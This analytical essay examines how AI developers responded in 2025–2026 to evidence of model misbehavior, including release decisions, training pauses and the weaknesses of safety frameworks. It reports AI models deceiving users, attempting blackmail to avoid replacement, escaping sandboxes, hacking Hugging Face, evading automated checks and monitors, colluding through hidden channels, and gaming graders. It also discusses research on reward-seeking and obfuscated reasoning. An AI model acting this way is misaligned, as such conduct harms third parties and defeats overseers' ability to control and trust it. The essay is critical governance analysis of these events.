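Apollo Research found something closer to scheming in an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. When deception would help the snapshot reach its assigned goal, it deceived people so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, inside Anthropic or outside. The snapshot also tried to undermine its developers' intentions, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card in May 2025.

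The snapshot was still in development, so Anthropic could keep training it. The company's policy at the time set capability thresholds but had no provision for an outside tester to veto a release over a model's behavior.

Anthropic released a later version on May 22. Its own tests of the snapshot had found much the same behavior as Apollo's, and the company traced the problem largely to the snapshot's tendency to follow harmful instructions from whoever was deploying it. Further training reduced this tendency. The evidence for releasing the model came mainly from Anthropic's tests of later versions. Apollo's published assessment covered only the snapshot, so it did not confirm that the problem was fixed.

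The version that Anthropic released also had an adverse finding. In an invented scenario, the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and that the engineer had a secret. It tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the replacement was supposed to share its values. Anthropic had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Anthropic reported the result and released the model anyway. No rule required it to explain what rate would have been too high.

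Capability findings had a different effect in the same release. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Under its policy, that uncertainty was enough to call for stronger security and deployment protections, which Anthropic put in place as a precaution. An explicit recommendation not to deploy the snapshot because of its behavior had no comparable effect under the policy.

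### The long-running model that staff had to stop using

OpenAI's next case came from ordinary work inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. It had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The model often kept trying when it ran into a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user.

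In one task, the model worked on a public benchmark where entrants compete to cut the number of steps needed to train a small language model, and it found a substantial improvement. Its instructions were to share results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in, and then published its work.

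OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leak wasn't serious, since it revealed only a better way to train a small model. But it shows that a developer can revoke a model's access and still be unable to undo what the model did with it.

In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. When an automated check blocked it, it found a way past the check and told the user it was doing so. Each step could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed these failures, partly because the tests were designed for models that work for shorter periods.

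The model was in limited internal deployment, and OpenAI cited no rule that required it to act. It paused staff access and made four changes:

- It built new tests from the failures that staff had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, which helped it stay within them.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the model's work and can pause it.
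- It gave users a better view of what the model had done.

To decide whether to restore access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' computing resources. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. A stricter grader might have rated both cases as more severe, since luck and existing permissions prevented the damage.

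The replay tested the monitor more than the model. A good result meant that OpenAI was more likely to catch misbehavior, but by itself it was little evidence of whether the model had become less inclined to misbehave. Some evidence on that came later, when OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks afterward, had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards.

### The Hugging Face incident

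OpenAI published that account on July 20. The next day, it disclosed a much worse incident in another part of the company, where monitoring had been weaker.

To measure the full strength of its models' hacking abilities, OpenAI had been testing them with some safeguards reduced. The agents got around the controls isolating them, took over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. According to a September report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinizes OpenAI's corporate restructuring, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they were not supposed to have. Around 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, where they ran code on its production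 servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code.

Several warnings came first:

- **May 12:** Agents working on supposedly separate tasks began communicating on an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI noticed that month but did not understand its significance.
- **June 27:** OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to the hacking evaluation. They advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required".
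- **July 4:** The agents' activity crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and restarted the evaluations on July 7.
- **Later in July:** The agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend, taking more than 17,000 separate actions. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

Not For Private Gain calls the attack foreseeable and avoidable. The warnings were less clear, at least in May, than they look in hindsight. But by June 27, OpenAI had linked evidence of suspicious behavior to a specific evaluation, and its staff still let the evaluation continue.

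All of this happened at the research stage, before OpenAI was considering a release. OpenAI's framework had no threshold for this kind of behavior. The company monitored the written reasoning of some models, but not in these evaluations. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. Underestimating the model's capabilities therefore left OpenAI less able to see how its models behaved.

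OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed these jobs one at a time, restarting some under new controls and requiring changes to others. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and put its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

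The models' behavior may not have been the only reason for the pause, because OpenAI had also just found that Astra, a different model, might have Critical ability in cybersecurity. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but acknowledged that the incident had made the work more urgent. On September 1, OpenAI gave a simpler account, saying that the two-week pause came after the incident and was meant to harden its training systems. The incident probably affected the timing and the choice of fixes, but the capability finding might have forced some of the same changes on its own.

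The largest run stayed on hold while OpenAI trained and tested models on a smaller scale to see how they behaved and whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI had said it wanted more evidence of alignment before proceeding. It restarted the run on August 28, after introducing new safety and security requirements, and kept some smaller experiments on hold. When it announced the restart, it did not say how well the models had to behave in the smaller runs.

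### GPT-6 Astra: held back for its abilities, released despite its behavior

By contrast, a written capability rule clearly applied to Astra's release. Once OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber ability, its framework required it to slow development until it had adequate safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Much of the work it paused on August 7 was still on hold eleven days later. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work with tools, not just its training and testing.

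The evidence for releasing Astra came from tests of both the model and its safeguards. Astra refused far more harmful cyber requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and respected restrictions better in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI also tested its production safeguards retrospectively and concluded that they would have prevented the Hugging Face attack had they been running. On September 1, it confirmed the Critical rating and judged Astra's safeguards sufficient. It released Astra two days later, at first limiting the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI warned customers that the extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

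Even here, the written rule settled only part of the decision, because the framework required OpenAI to stop but did not specify which safeguards would be adequate at Critical. OpenAI had intended to update the document before any model reached that level but had not done so, and it had to work out the conditions for continuing while under pressure to release the model. Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising its protections "at the moment of need".

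Astra's behavior had no comparable effect. OpenAI released the model without stating any condition related to the attacks in AISI's simulations. One could defend the decision, since clearer instructions nearly eliminated the attacks and OpenAI had added monitoring that could stop them. But OpenAI made that argument in general terms, without first setting an attack rate it would have considered unacceptable.

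OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol before the honeypot test, in which Sol went after forbidden targets in more than half of runs. OpenAI presented the result mainly as a sign of how much Astra had improved. It noted that the test ran without Sol's production safeguards, and it announced no new restriction on Sol in the same post. That may have been reasonable, since customers use Sol with those safeguards on. Still, when a test comes after release, the developer has to decide whether the result would have changed the release decision, and the post did not address this.

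### The September pause

On September 20, less than three weeks after Astra's release, a research model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot over the live internet for help with a question. It was supposed to answer research questions using an offline copy of the web. The motive appears to have been ordinary overeagerness, but the breach mattered more because OpenAI had been relying on the model having no internet access.

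This time, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI did have a written rule about behavior by then, the 30-minute limit on unresolved alerts it had introduced in August. The rule seems to fit the incident, and a stop within half an hour would have prevented most of those two and a half hours, but such a rule is of limited use if nobody has checked that the stop mechanism works.

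OpenAI had a different reason for the wider pause. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," the company wrote, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It had also assumed that its monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The monitoring did detect this one, but the first assumption was now false, and other training runs also depended on it. OpenAI therefore paused training, evaluation and work with tools for all its most capable models, without needing to decide whether the model involved was dangerous or merely persistent.

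Before resuming training, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out more adversarial testing. For the testing, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of the training environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that their findings included escapes from isolated machines, new routes to the internet and communication between supposedly separate tasks. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of the flaws, in the widely used data compression tool Brotli, could have let attackers run code on systems outside OpenAI. OpenAI fixed the flaws in its own systems and resumed training on October 1, with no live internet access. It did not resume the run in which the model had escaped, and planned to start again with better alignment training.

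These conditions are stronger than those in most of the other cases because people could tell what OpenAI had to test, but outsiders could not easily check the results. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

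By then, OpenAI was also reviewing its agents' past activity and had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity. Some of the incidents were minor, but the number of organizations suggests that OpenAI made earlier decisions with an incomplete record of what its models did.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: the model OpenAI did not release

While that pause was still in force, OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it had become worse in two ways. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive, in that it was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and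 sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

The two faults make each other worse. If an agent exceeds its permissions and reports it accurately, the user can undo the damage and give clearer instructions next time. If it also misreports what it did, the user may not know that anything needs fixing.

OpenAI's researchers found these problems in internal testing, shortly before the planned external release. On September 28, Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". No capability threshold explains the decision. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the highest cyber rating less than four weeks earlier, so it could have released a model with similar abilities under similar safeguards. The decision fits much better with OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o rollback, which named deception as a reason to block a launch. Outsiders still can't determine where the bar was from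 that promise or Jain's remark.

Early reports differed on how final the decision was. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, described a delay, while Zeff reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would concentrate on making later models safer. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) said the company had chosen not to release it. OpenAI moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November.

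GPT-6.2 Astra behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, so OpenAI may have been requiring that a new model not behave noticeably worse than the last one, though two models are too few to establish this. The obvious weakness of such a standard is that it would allow any faults the last model had, such as GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outside targets in AISI's simulations.

The finding may not have been the only influence on OpenAI's decision. Beaumont noted that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, while the companies were under pressure over their models' conduct. OpenAI had also paused its most advanced training the week before. These circumstances gave it extra reasons to show restraint, and we cannot tell from a single decision whether it would have decided the same way without them.

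Independent researchers mostly approved of the decision but were unhappy about how little they could learn from it. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not address its cause. That warning also applies to OpenAI's long-running model, because OpenAI had drawn some of its new tests from the failures it was trying to fix. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information did not show how likely GPT-6.1 Astra was to cause harm.

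### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that, after the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic found its own models had also broken into real systems during tests. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* put some of the blame on the models, concluding that they had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

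These findings contributed to Anthropic's higher misalignment risk rating, but Anthropic still released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. The pause in general releases that it announced the same month is harder to classify because its stated purpose could cover concerns about capability, misuse or behavior.

According to a news article that Rep. Lieu's office posted as *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an independent company testing one of Meta's unfinished models mistakenly gave it internet access through a misconfiguration, and the model hacked a third party's system. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Both cases show that the problem was not limited to OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither disclosure establishes that Meta or Google held back a model as a result.

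When a model misbehaves in a misconfigured test, the developer can easily blame the configuration, and is often partly right. Fixing the configuration prevents that accident, but it doesn't change what the model will do the next time somebody makes a similar mistake. A developer that only fixes the test therefore hasn't really addressed the propensity finding.

### Two delays with no public explanation

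OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit that oversees the company, and it can require changes to a release or stop it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for information or data had also delayed other models, and that the company had not resisted.

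Not For Private Gain found this encouraging but noted that nobody outside the company knows when or why the committee used its power. The two requests could have concerned deception, a dangerous ability, weak security or unfinished testing, so they can't be reliably matched to any of the decisions above. The testimony does show that the committee has delayed models in practice, which the Preparedness Framework alone could not. The group also doubts that a committee of part-time board members, with no publicly known staff of its own, can review the company's decisions thoroughly.

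### What the findings led to

| Case | Release stage | Main response | Did a written rule decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update (April 2025) | External release | Return to the previous version | No |
| Claude Opus 4 snapshot (May 2025) | Before release | More training, then release of a later version | No |
| OpenAI's long-running model (2026) | Limited staff use | Access paused; retraining and monitoring | None cited |
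| Hugging Face incident (July 2026) | Research | Training paused; isolation and monitoring | No rule on behavior; a capability rule also applied to Astra |
| GPT-6 Astra (August–September 2026) | Development and release | Work paused; advanced cyber functions restricted | Yes, a capability threshold |
| Internet access during training (September 2026) | Research | Training paused; affected run abandoned | A rule on alerts applied to the run; the wider pause was a judgment |
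| Anthropic's test incidents (July–September 2026) | Testing | Higher risk rating; later models still released | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Before external release | Release canceled | An unpublished "bar" |

Retraining and closer monitoring were the most common responses. Developers unsurprisingly try these first, since they can usually do both without giving up a product. They restricted customer access mainly because of concern about what a model could do, as with Astra's cyber functions. Only GPT-6.1 Astra clearly lost its external release because of how it behaved.

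Developers decided all of these cases at their own discretion rather than by applying a published limit on a model's propensities. OpenAI accepted large losses at least twice, when it stopped its frontier training and when it gave up a finished model. It also used that discretion to continue the hacking evaluation after June 27 and to launch GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. These cases don't show which outcome is more typical, because companies choose which decisions to disclose. Kolter's two delays would have stayed unknown without a lawsuit, and a developer that quietly retrains a deceptive model before announcing it may never mention the finding. OpenAI may appear so often in the list because its models misbehaved more or because it disclosed more.

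Real incidents generally prompted faster and broader action than laboratory results did, partly because nobody could dismiss a real break-in as an artifact of the test. The Hugging Face incident and the September escape each stopped work across much of OpenAI's research, whereas AISI's simulated attacks led to more experiments. But a developer that waits for a real incident has to let some of the harm happen first.

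Propensity evidence also played a limited role in the decisions to resume work. After both training pauses, OpenAI relied heavily on stronger isolation and monitoring, and it restored access to the long-running model after testing whether a monitor could catch its misbehavior. This approach is better suited to internal use, where the developer controls the environment, than to external release, where customers connect the model to systems the developer has never tested.

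## What goes wrong without a stated rule?

A developer can decide well without a published limit on behavior, as OpenAI arguably did when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. But it can also retrain a model until it passes, interpret an odd result favorably, or lower a standard that has become expensive to meet, and outsiders have little basis for holding it accountable. A written rule would fix some of these problems. It would not help much with a model that has learned what testers look for, and a badly designed rule could give developers a reason to test less.

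### Training against the test

When a test turns up bad behavior, the natural response is to train it away and rerun the test. The second result is weaker evidence than the first, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, and a model can score better either by losing the bad tendency or by learning what this sort of test penalizes.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a simple version of the problem. OpenAI researchers had a model that cheated on coding tasks and often stated its plan in its written reasoning. When they penalized reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to leave the intention out and kept cheating. Anyone who checked only the reasoning would have thought the cheating had stopped.

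*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies a more general habit called reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model does what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards the right things, such a model behaves exactly like one that follows its developers' intentions, so developers can't tell the two apart with ordinary tests.

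The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, told them apart by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

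Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model may conclude that it is being tested, as GPT-5.5 did in one of the paper's examples. The researchers also needed the grader and users to disagree, because a model told only what the grader wants might reasonably assume that users want the same thing.

They measured reward-seeking as

Δ = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

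R₁ is how often the model shows a behavior when it believes the grader rewards that behavior, and R₂ is how often it does so when it believes the grader rewards the opposite. The table applies these measures to broken promises in two checkpoints (intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 model. The last column expresses the gap between R₁ and R₂ as an odds ratio.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Ratio of odds |
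|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | About 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | About 68 |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. A developer that convinced this model that honesty earns a high score could therefore have seen the rate fall to 9% and concluded that the model had become honest. The model would still have been doing what it expected the grader to reward, so nobody could have predicted from the test how it would act when it expected no grader or a careless one.

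The usual remedy is more varied training, but this may not help, because a model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards gets full marks on every task. Across 14 coding tests, the o3 checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

OpenAI had given these checkpoints no safety training, so the figures don't describe any model it released. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that something else about their documents favored the grader. But when they tested the method on short programming tasks, using three models they had trained to please a known authority, it identified the right authority each time.

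Developers should still fix known faults, because that is how models improve, and improvements can carry over to new situations, as Astra's did to a test that OpenAI built only after training the model. A little of the wrong training pressure may also do little harm. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* examined models whose written reasoning the company had scored by mistake during training, and found no clear loss of monitorability, although OpenAI would expect one if the pressure were strong enough. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer thought this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused.

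A retrained model may be better, but the test that exposed the fault is a poor way to find out. A rule could bar developers from relying on that test. Somebody would still have to build a new test that the model doesn't recognize, which is a research problem.

### Choosing the reading afterwards

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better than earlier models in alignment tests but also detected more often that it was being tested. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, researchers found patterns of internal activity that seemed to represent that a scenario was artificial. When they suppressed these patterns, the model mentioned being tested much less and in some cases misbehaved more. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

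One reassuring reading is that the model still behaved well when the researchers removed much of its awareness. Pan, an AI safety researcher, emphasizes that the awareness seems to have made the model look better than it was. Both readings are fair. A developer could have chosen between them by deciding beforehand how much worse the model could behave with its awareness suppressed before the result counted against release. The argument over Astra's clean honeypot record has the same problem, since OpenAI had not said in advance what a suspiciously good result would look like.

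A test is relevant to a decision only if some possible result would have changed it. Before the test, a developer can name that result fairly easily. Afterwards, it has a finished product and perhaps a launch date, and it can nearly always find a decent explanation for a bad result, such as that the scenario was unrealistic, the instructions were vague, or the model detected that it was being tested. Critics can explain away a good result in the same way.

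The published frameworks do little to limit this freedom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and most companies used phrases like "may consider" even for actions as important as pausing development. Planned defenses against loss of control were mostly descriptions of open research.

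Those low totals partly reflect a demanding benchmark, since aviation had decades to work out its practices. The study also scored what companies had written, which may differ from what they do, and Anthropic and OpenAI have changed their rules since. But much of the vagueness was avoidable even then, because a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

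OpenAI, for example, requires its safeguards against misalignment to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of a model getting around human control and doing severe harm. AI Lab Watch objects in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that this standard would fit any dangerous ability. OpenAI also lists several ways to meet the standard without specifying which, or how many, would be enough.

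Anthropic's experience points the other way. It set capability levels in advance but found them "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models came to pass most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

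This is a serious objection to thresholds that describe an ability in words. It has less force against a simple count. A limit of "no more than 5 attacks in 500 runs" might be wrong, but nobody would have to argue about whether 60 attacks exceeds it. But a count fixed in advance can't cover behavior nobody thought to test for, so developers will always have to interpret some surprises after the fact.

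### Looking worse for looking harder

Suppose two developers each have a model that sabotages a task once in 1,000 runs. One runs its test 10,000 times and is almost certain to catch the behavior, while the other runs it 100 times and has about a 90% chance of missing it. A reader comparing their system cards could wrongly conclude that the developer that tested more thoroughly had the more dangerous model.

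Public comparisons are open to the same distortion. Højmark and colleagues mention that when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with that setup. This is a bad result for Sol, but METR can rank only the models it has tested, so a developer that doesn't allow outside testing never appears in the ranking.

Skipped tests leave no record, so it's hard to show that developers have skipped any for this reason. The best available evidence is testimony about a related pressure. Under its old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the highest capability thresholds. In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), the Anthropic employee who led the rewriting of the policy, recalls "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's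 systems lacked the relevant capabilities. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. He had a reason to stress the old policy's faults, since he was defending a change he had pushed for, but the admission is unflattering to his employer.

Anthropic's two statements about its automated-research threshold in November 2026 fit his account. The company said the threshold was met when this triggered no clear obligation to delay, and said it was not met for Claude Mythos 5.2, when the opposite judgment might have had consequences. This is only weak support, because the first statement relied partly on expected future models. Propensity findings leave even more room for this sort of pressure because they are usually easier to explain away.

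Openness does have rewards. Anthropic, which publishes a great deal, came first in the SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues. They argue that companies respond to public assessments when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Karnofsky hopes that outsiders will compare companies' risk reports and press the weaker ones to improve. OpenAI and Anthropic kept publishing embarrassing results throughout 2026, so the incentive to stay quiet is not overwhelming.

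Still, companies get most of this credit for having good procedures and much less for reporting that a model attacked somebody. A rule that blocks a release over any recorded failure would give developers more reason not to look for failures, unless every developer had to run the same minimum set of tests, and no developer can impose that on its competitors.

### Standards that move when they become costly

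xAI's 50% ceiling on lying shows that even a number can give way. The company then released Grok Code Fast 1 with a MASK score of 71.9%, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, and explained that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%.

A coding model should arguably be treated differently, since MASK tests for lying in conversation. But a coding agent can do more damage unsupervised than a chatbot can, which could equally justify a stricter limit. An exemption would also have been more convincing if xAI had written it before it had a model that needed one.

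OpenAI wrote its exception in advance. A section on "marginal risk" in its 2025 framework lets it reduce safeguards when another developer has already released a system so dangerous that doing so adds little risk. OpenAI promises to remain more protective than that developer and to share information that backs this up. AI Lab Watch doesn't trust OpenAI to keep the promise but approves of the section, partly because it might make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. Measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall collectively, a drawback that Stelling and colleagues raise about several frameworks. Each careful company would only have to do better than the least careful one.

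The biggest dispute is about Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. *Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 (February 2026) removed that language. Anthropic kept its existing protections but turned some stronger ones, including security against theft by state-backed attackers, into recommendations for the whole industry.

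Anthropic argued that it could not meet the higher requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that described the strictest level of security as "currently not possible" and likely to need government help. Because evidence of danger would probably be ambiguous, a company that paused might not persuade others to stop, and would lose ground to less careful competitors. Anthropic could have rewritten the requirements to be easy to meet, but thought this would violate their spirit.

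Karnofsky adds that a company pausing alone would probably seem to be raising a false alarm. He says Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and that the old policy might then have required the company to stop for years. He concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but says the policy change corrected a design flaw and was not a response to newly high risk.

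The old commitment was also less firm than it looked. Its first version allowed Anthropic to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but the second version allowed this if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections.

Critics reply that people relied on the commitment as Anthropic had presented it, and that a promise gives little assurance if the company can rewrite it when it becomes hard to keep. They also question the idea that a careful company must keep up with careless ones, because a company that drops its limits to do so has become less careful itself.

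In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund were rather negative about the policy at first but became more positive. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own policies without adding the transparency that Anthropic had added. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred that it be honest about this rather than make a commitment it would not keep. They valued the new risk reports, but noted that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

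The collective-action problem is real, but Karnofsky overstated it when he wrote that no frontier company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. Less than six months later, OpenAI paused work on Astra under its capability rule, which shows that a written rule can stop work for a while in a competitive market. The pause lasted only weeks, and OpenAI then released the model, so it doesn't show that a company would accept a very long delay.

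The law doesn't prevent a developer from changing its own standards. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer can avoid a violation by changing the framework first. Unpublished limits are even easier to change, because nobody outside the company would know if, for example, OpenAI lowered its floor for monitorability next year.

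### Checking only at the door

A check at public release does not cover harm that occurs before customers have access. The break-in at Hugging Face and the long-running model's escape from its sandbox both happened before release, during research and staff use, so a release rule would not have applied to either.

OpenAI's 2025 framework covered misalignment in models used inside the company, which the previous version had addressed in one sentence. But AI Lab Watch noticed that only a High rating in cybersecurity clearly triggered those safeguards. A High rating in AI self-improvement triggered security controls but no misalignment safeguards. The omission is odd because a model that does much of a company's research has unusually good opportunities to sabotage it.

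When everything depends on one date, testing also gets less time. The same review reports that OpenAI had previously rushed evaluations to finish them before a launch instead of delaying it. A bad propensity result that arrives two days before release is hard to act on, and there is little time to check whether it was a fluke.

Anthropic's risk reports can cover models that only its staff use, and Williams and Freund knew of no other company that did this in a structured way in early 2026. But Anthropic itself decides whether an internal model is risky enough to include, so the reporting requirement applies only after Anthropic has recognized the risk.

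Developers have already begun to act earlier. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic paused work in the summer of 2026, they stopped particular parts of it, such as risky training environments and cyber tests, but still released models they had already trained. That makes sense if the danger was in the training environments. It also shows that a release decision is weak evidence of whether a company thinks its current work is safe.

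A rule for earlier stages could restrict what badly behaved models can access without banning them from the laboratory. Developers are supposed to find bad behavior during research, and Højmark and colleagues could not have done their study if a rule had forced OpenAI to delete every checkpoint that sided with its grader.

### What a rule would cure

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) separates problems that persist because the science is unsettled from problems where people agree on what to do but don't do it. It also has a category for conflicts with established risk management. The first two are worth separating here because a written rule helps most when a developer already has the evidence but hasn't committed to acting on it.

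| Failure | What a stated rule could change | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Training against the test | Stop the developer from relying on the same test | Tests that the model does not recognize |
| Choosing the reading afterwards | Fix the meaning of planned tests in advance | Judgment about unexpected behavior |
| Looking worse for looking harder | Little, and it could make matters worse | The same minimum tests for every developer |
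| Moving the standard | Make the change visible | Somebody else with the power to enforce it |
| Checking only at release | Set conditions for training and staff use | Outside access to what happens there |

Closing several of the gaps in the last column requires people outside the company. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends standard access for independent testers and stronger safeguards after release, because models increasingly recognize pre-release tests. Outside testers can't make a model less aware that it is being tested, but they have less reason than the company to accept a convenient explanation of the result.

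Voluntary rules can still have some effect without outside enforcement. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's old policy with making its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. The work required many teams to cooperate, and a public target gave them a reason to. He thinks the target worked because it was ambitious but achievable, whereas requirements that might have forced the company to stop for years mainly created pressure to avoid triggering them. A limit on misbehavior would probably last longer if a developer could meet it by confining or repairing the model than if one bad result required an indefinite halt.

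## How do capability and propensity combine into risk?

Confining a model reduces risk by giving it fewer chances to do damage, while repairing it reduces risk by making it less likely to take those chances. To compare the two, or to weigh either against a gain in capability, a developer needs some idea of how opportunity, propensity and capability combine into risk.

Engineers in other industries already have the outline. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a general standard for safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and Ziosi and colleagues give it priority when they apply established risk management to frontier AI. For a model that might do harm on its own initiative, one can split the probability into steps. The formula below is only an illustration, and the numbers that follow it are invented:

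expected harm = N × p × s × u × D

- N is the number of opportunities the model has to attempt something harmful.
- p is the chance that it makes an attempt at a given opportunity.
- s is the chance that an attempt succeeds.
- u is the chance that nobody stops a successful attempt in time.
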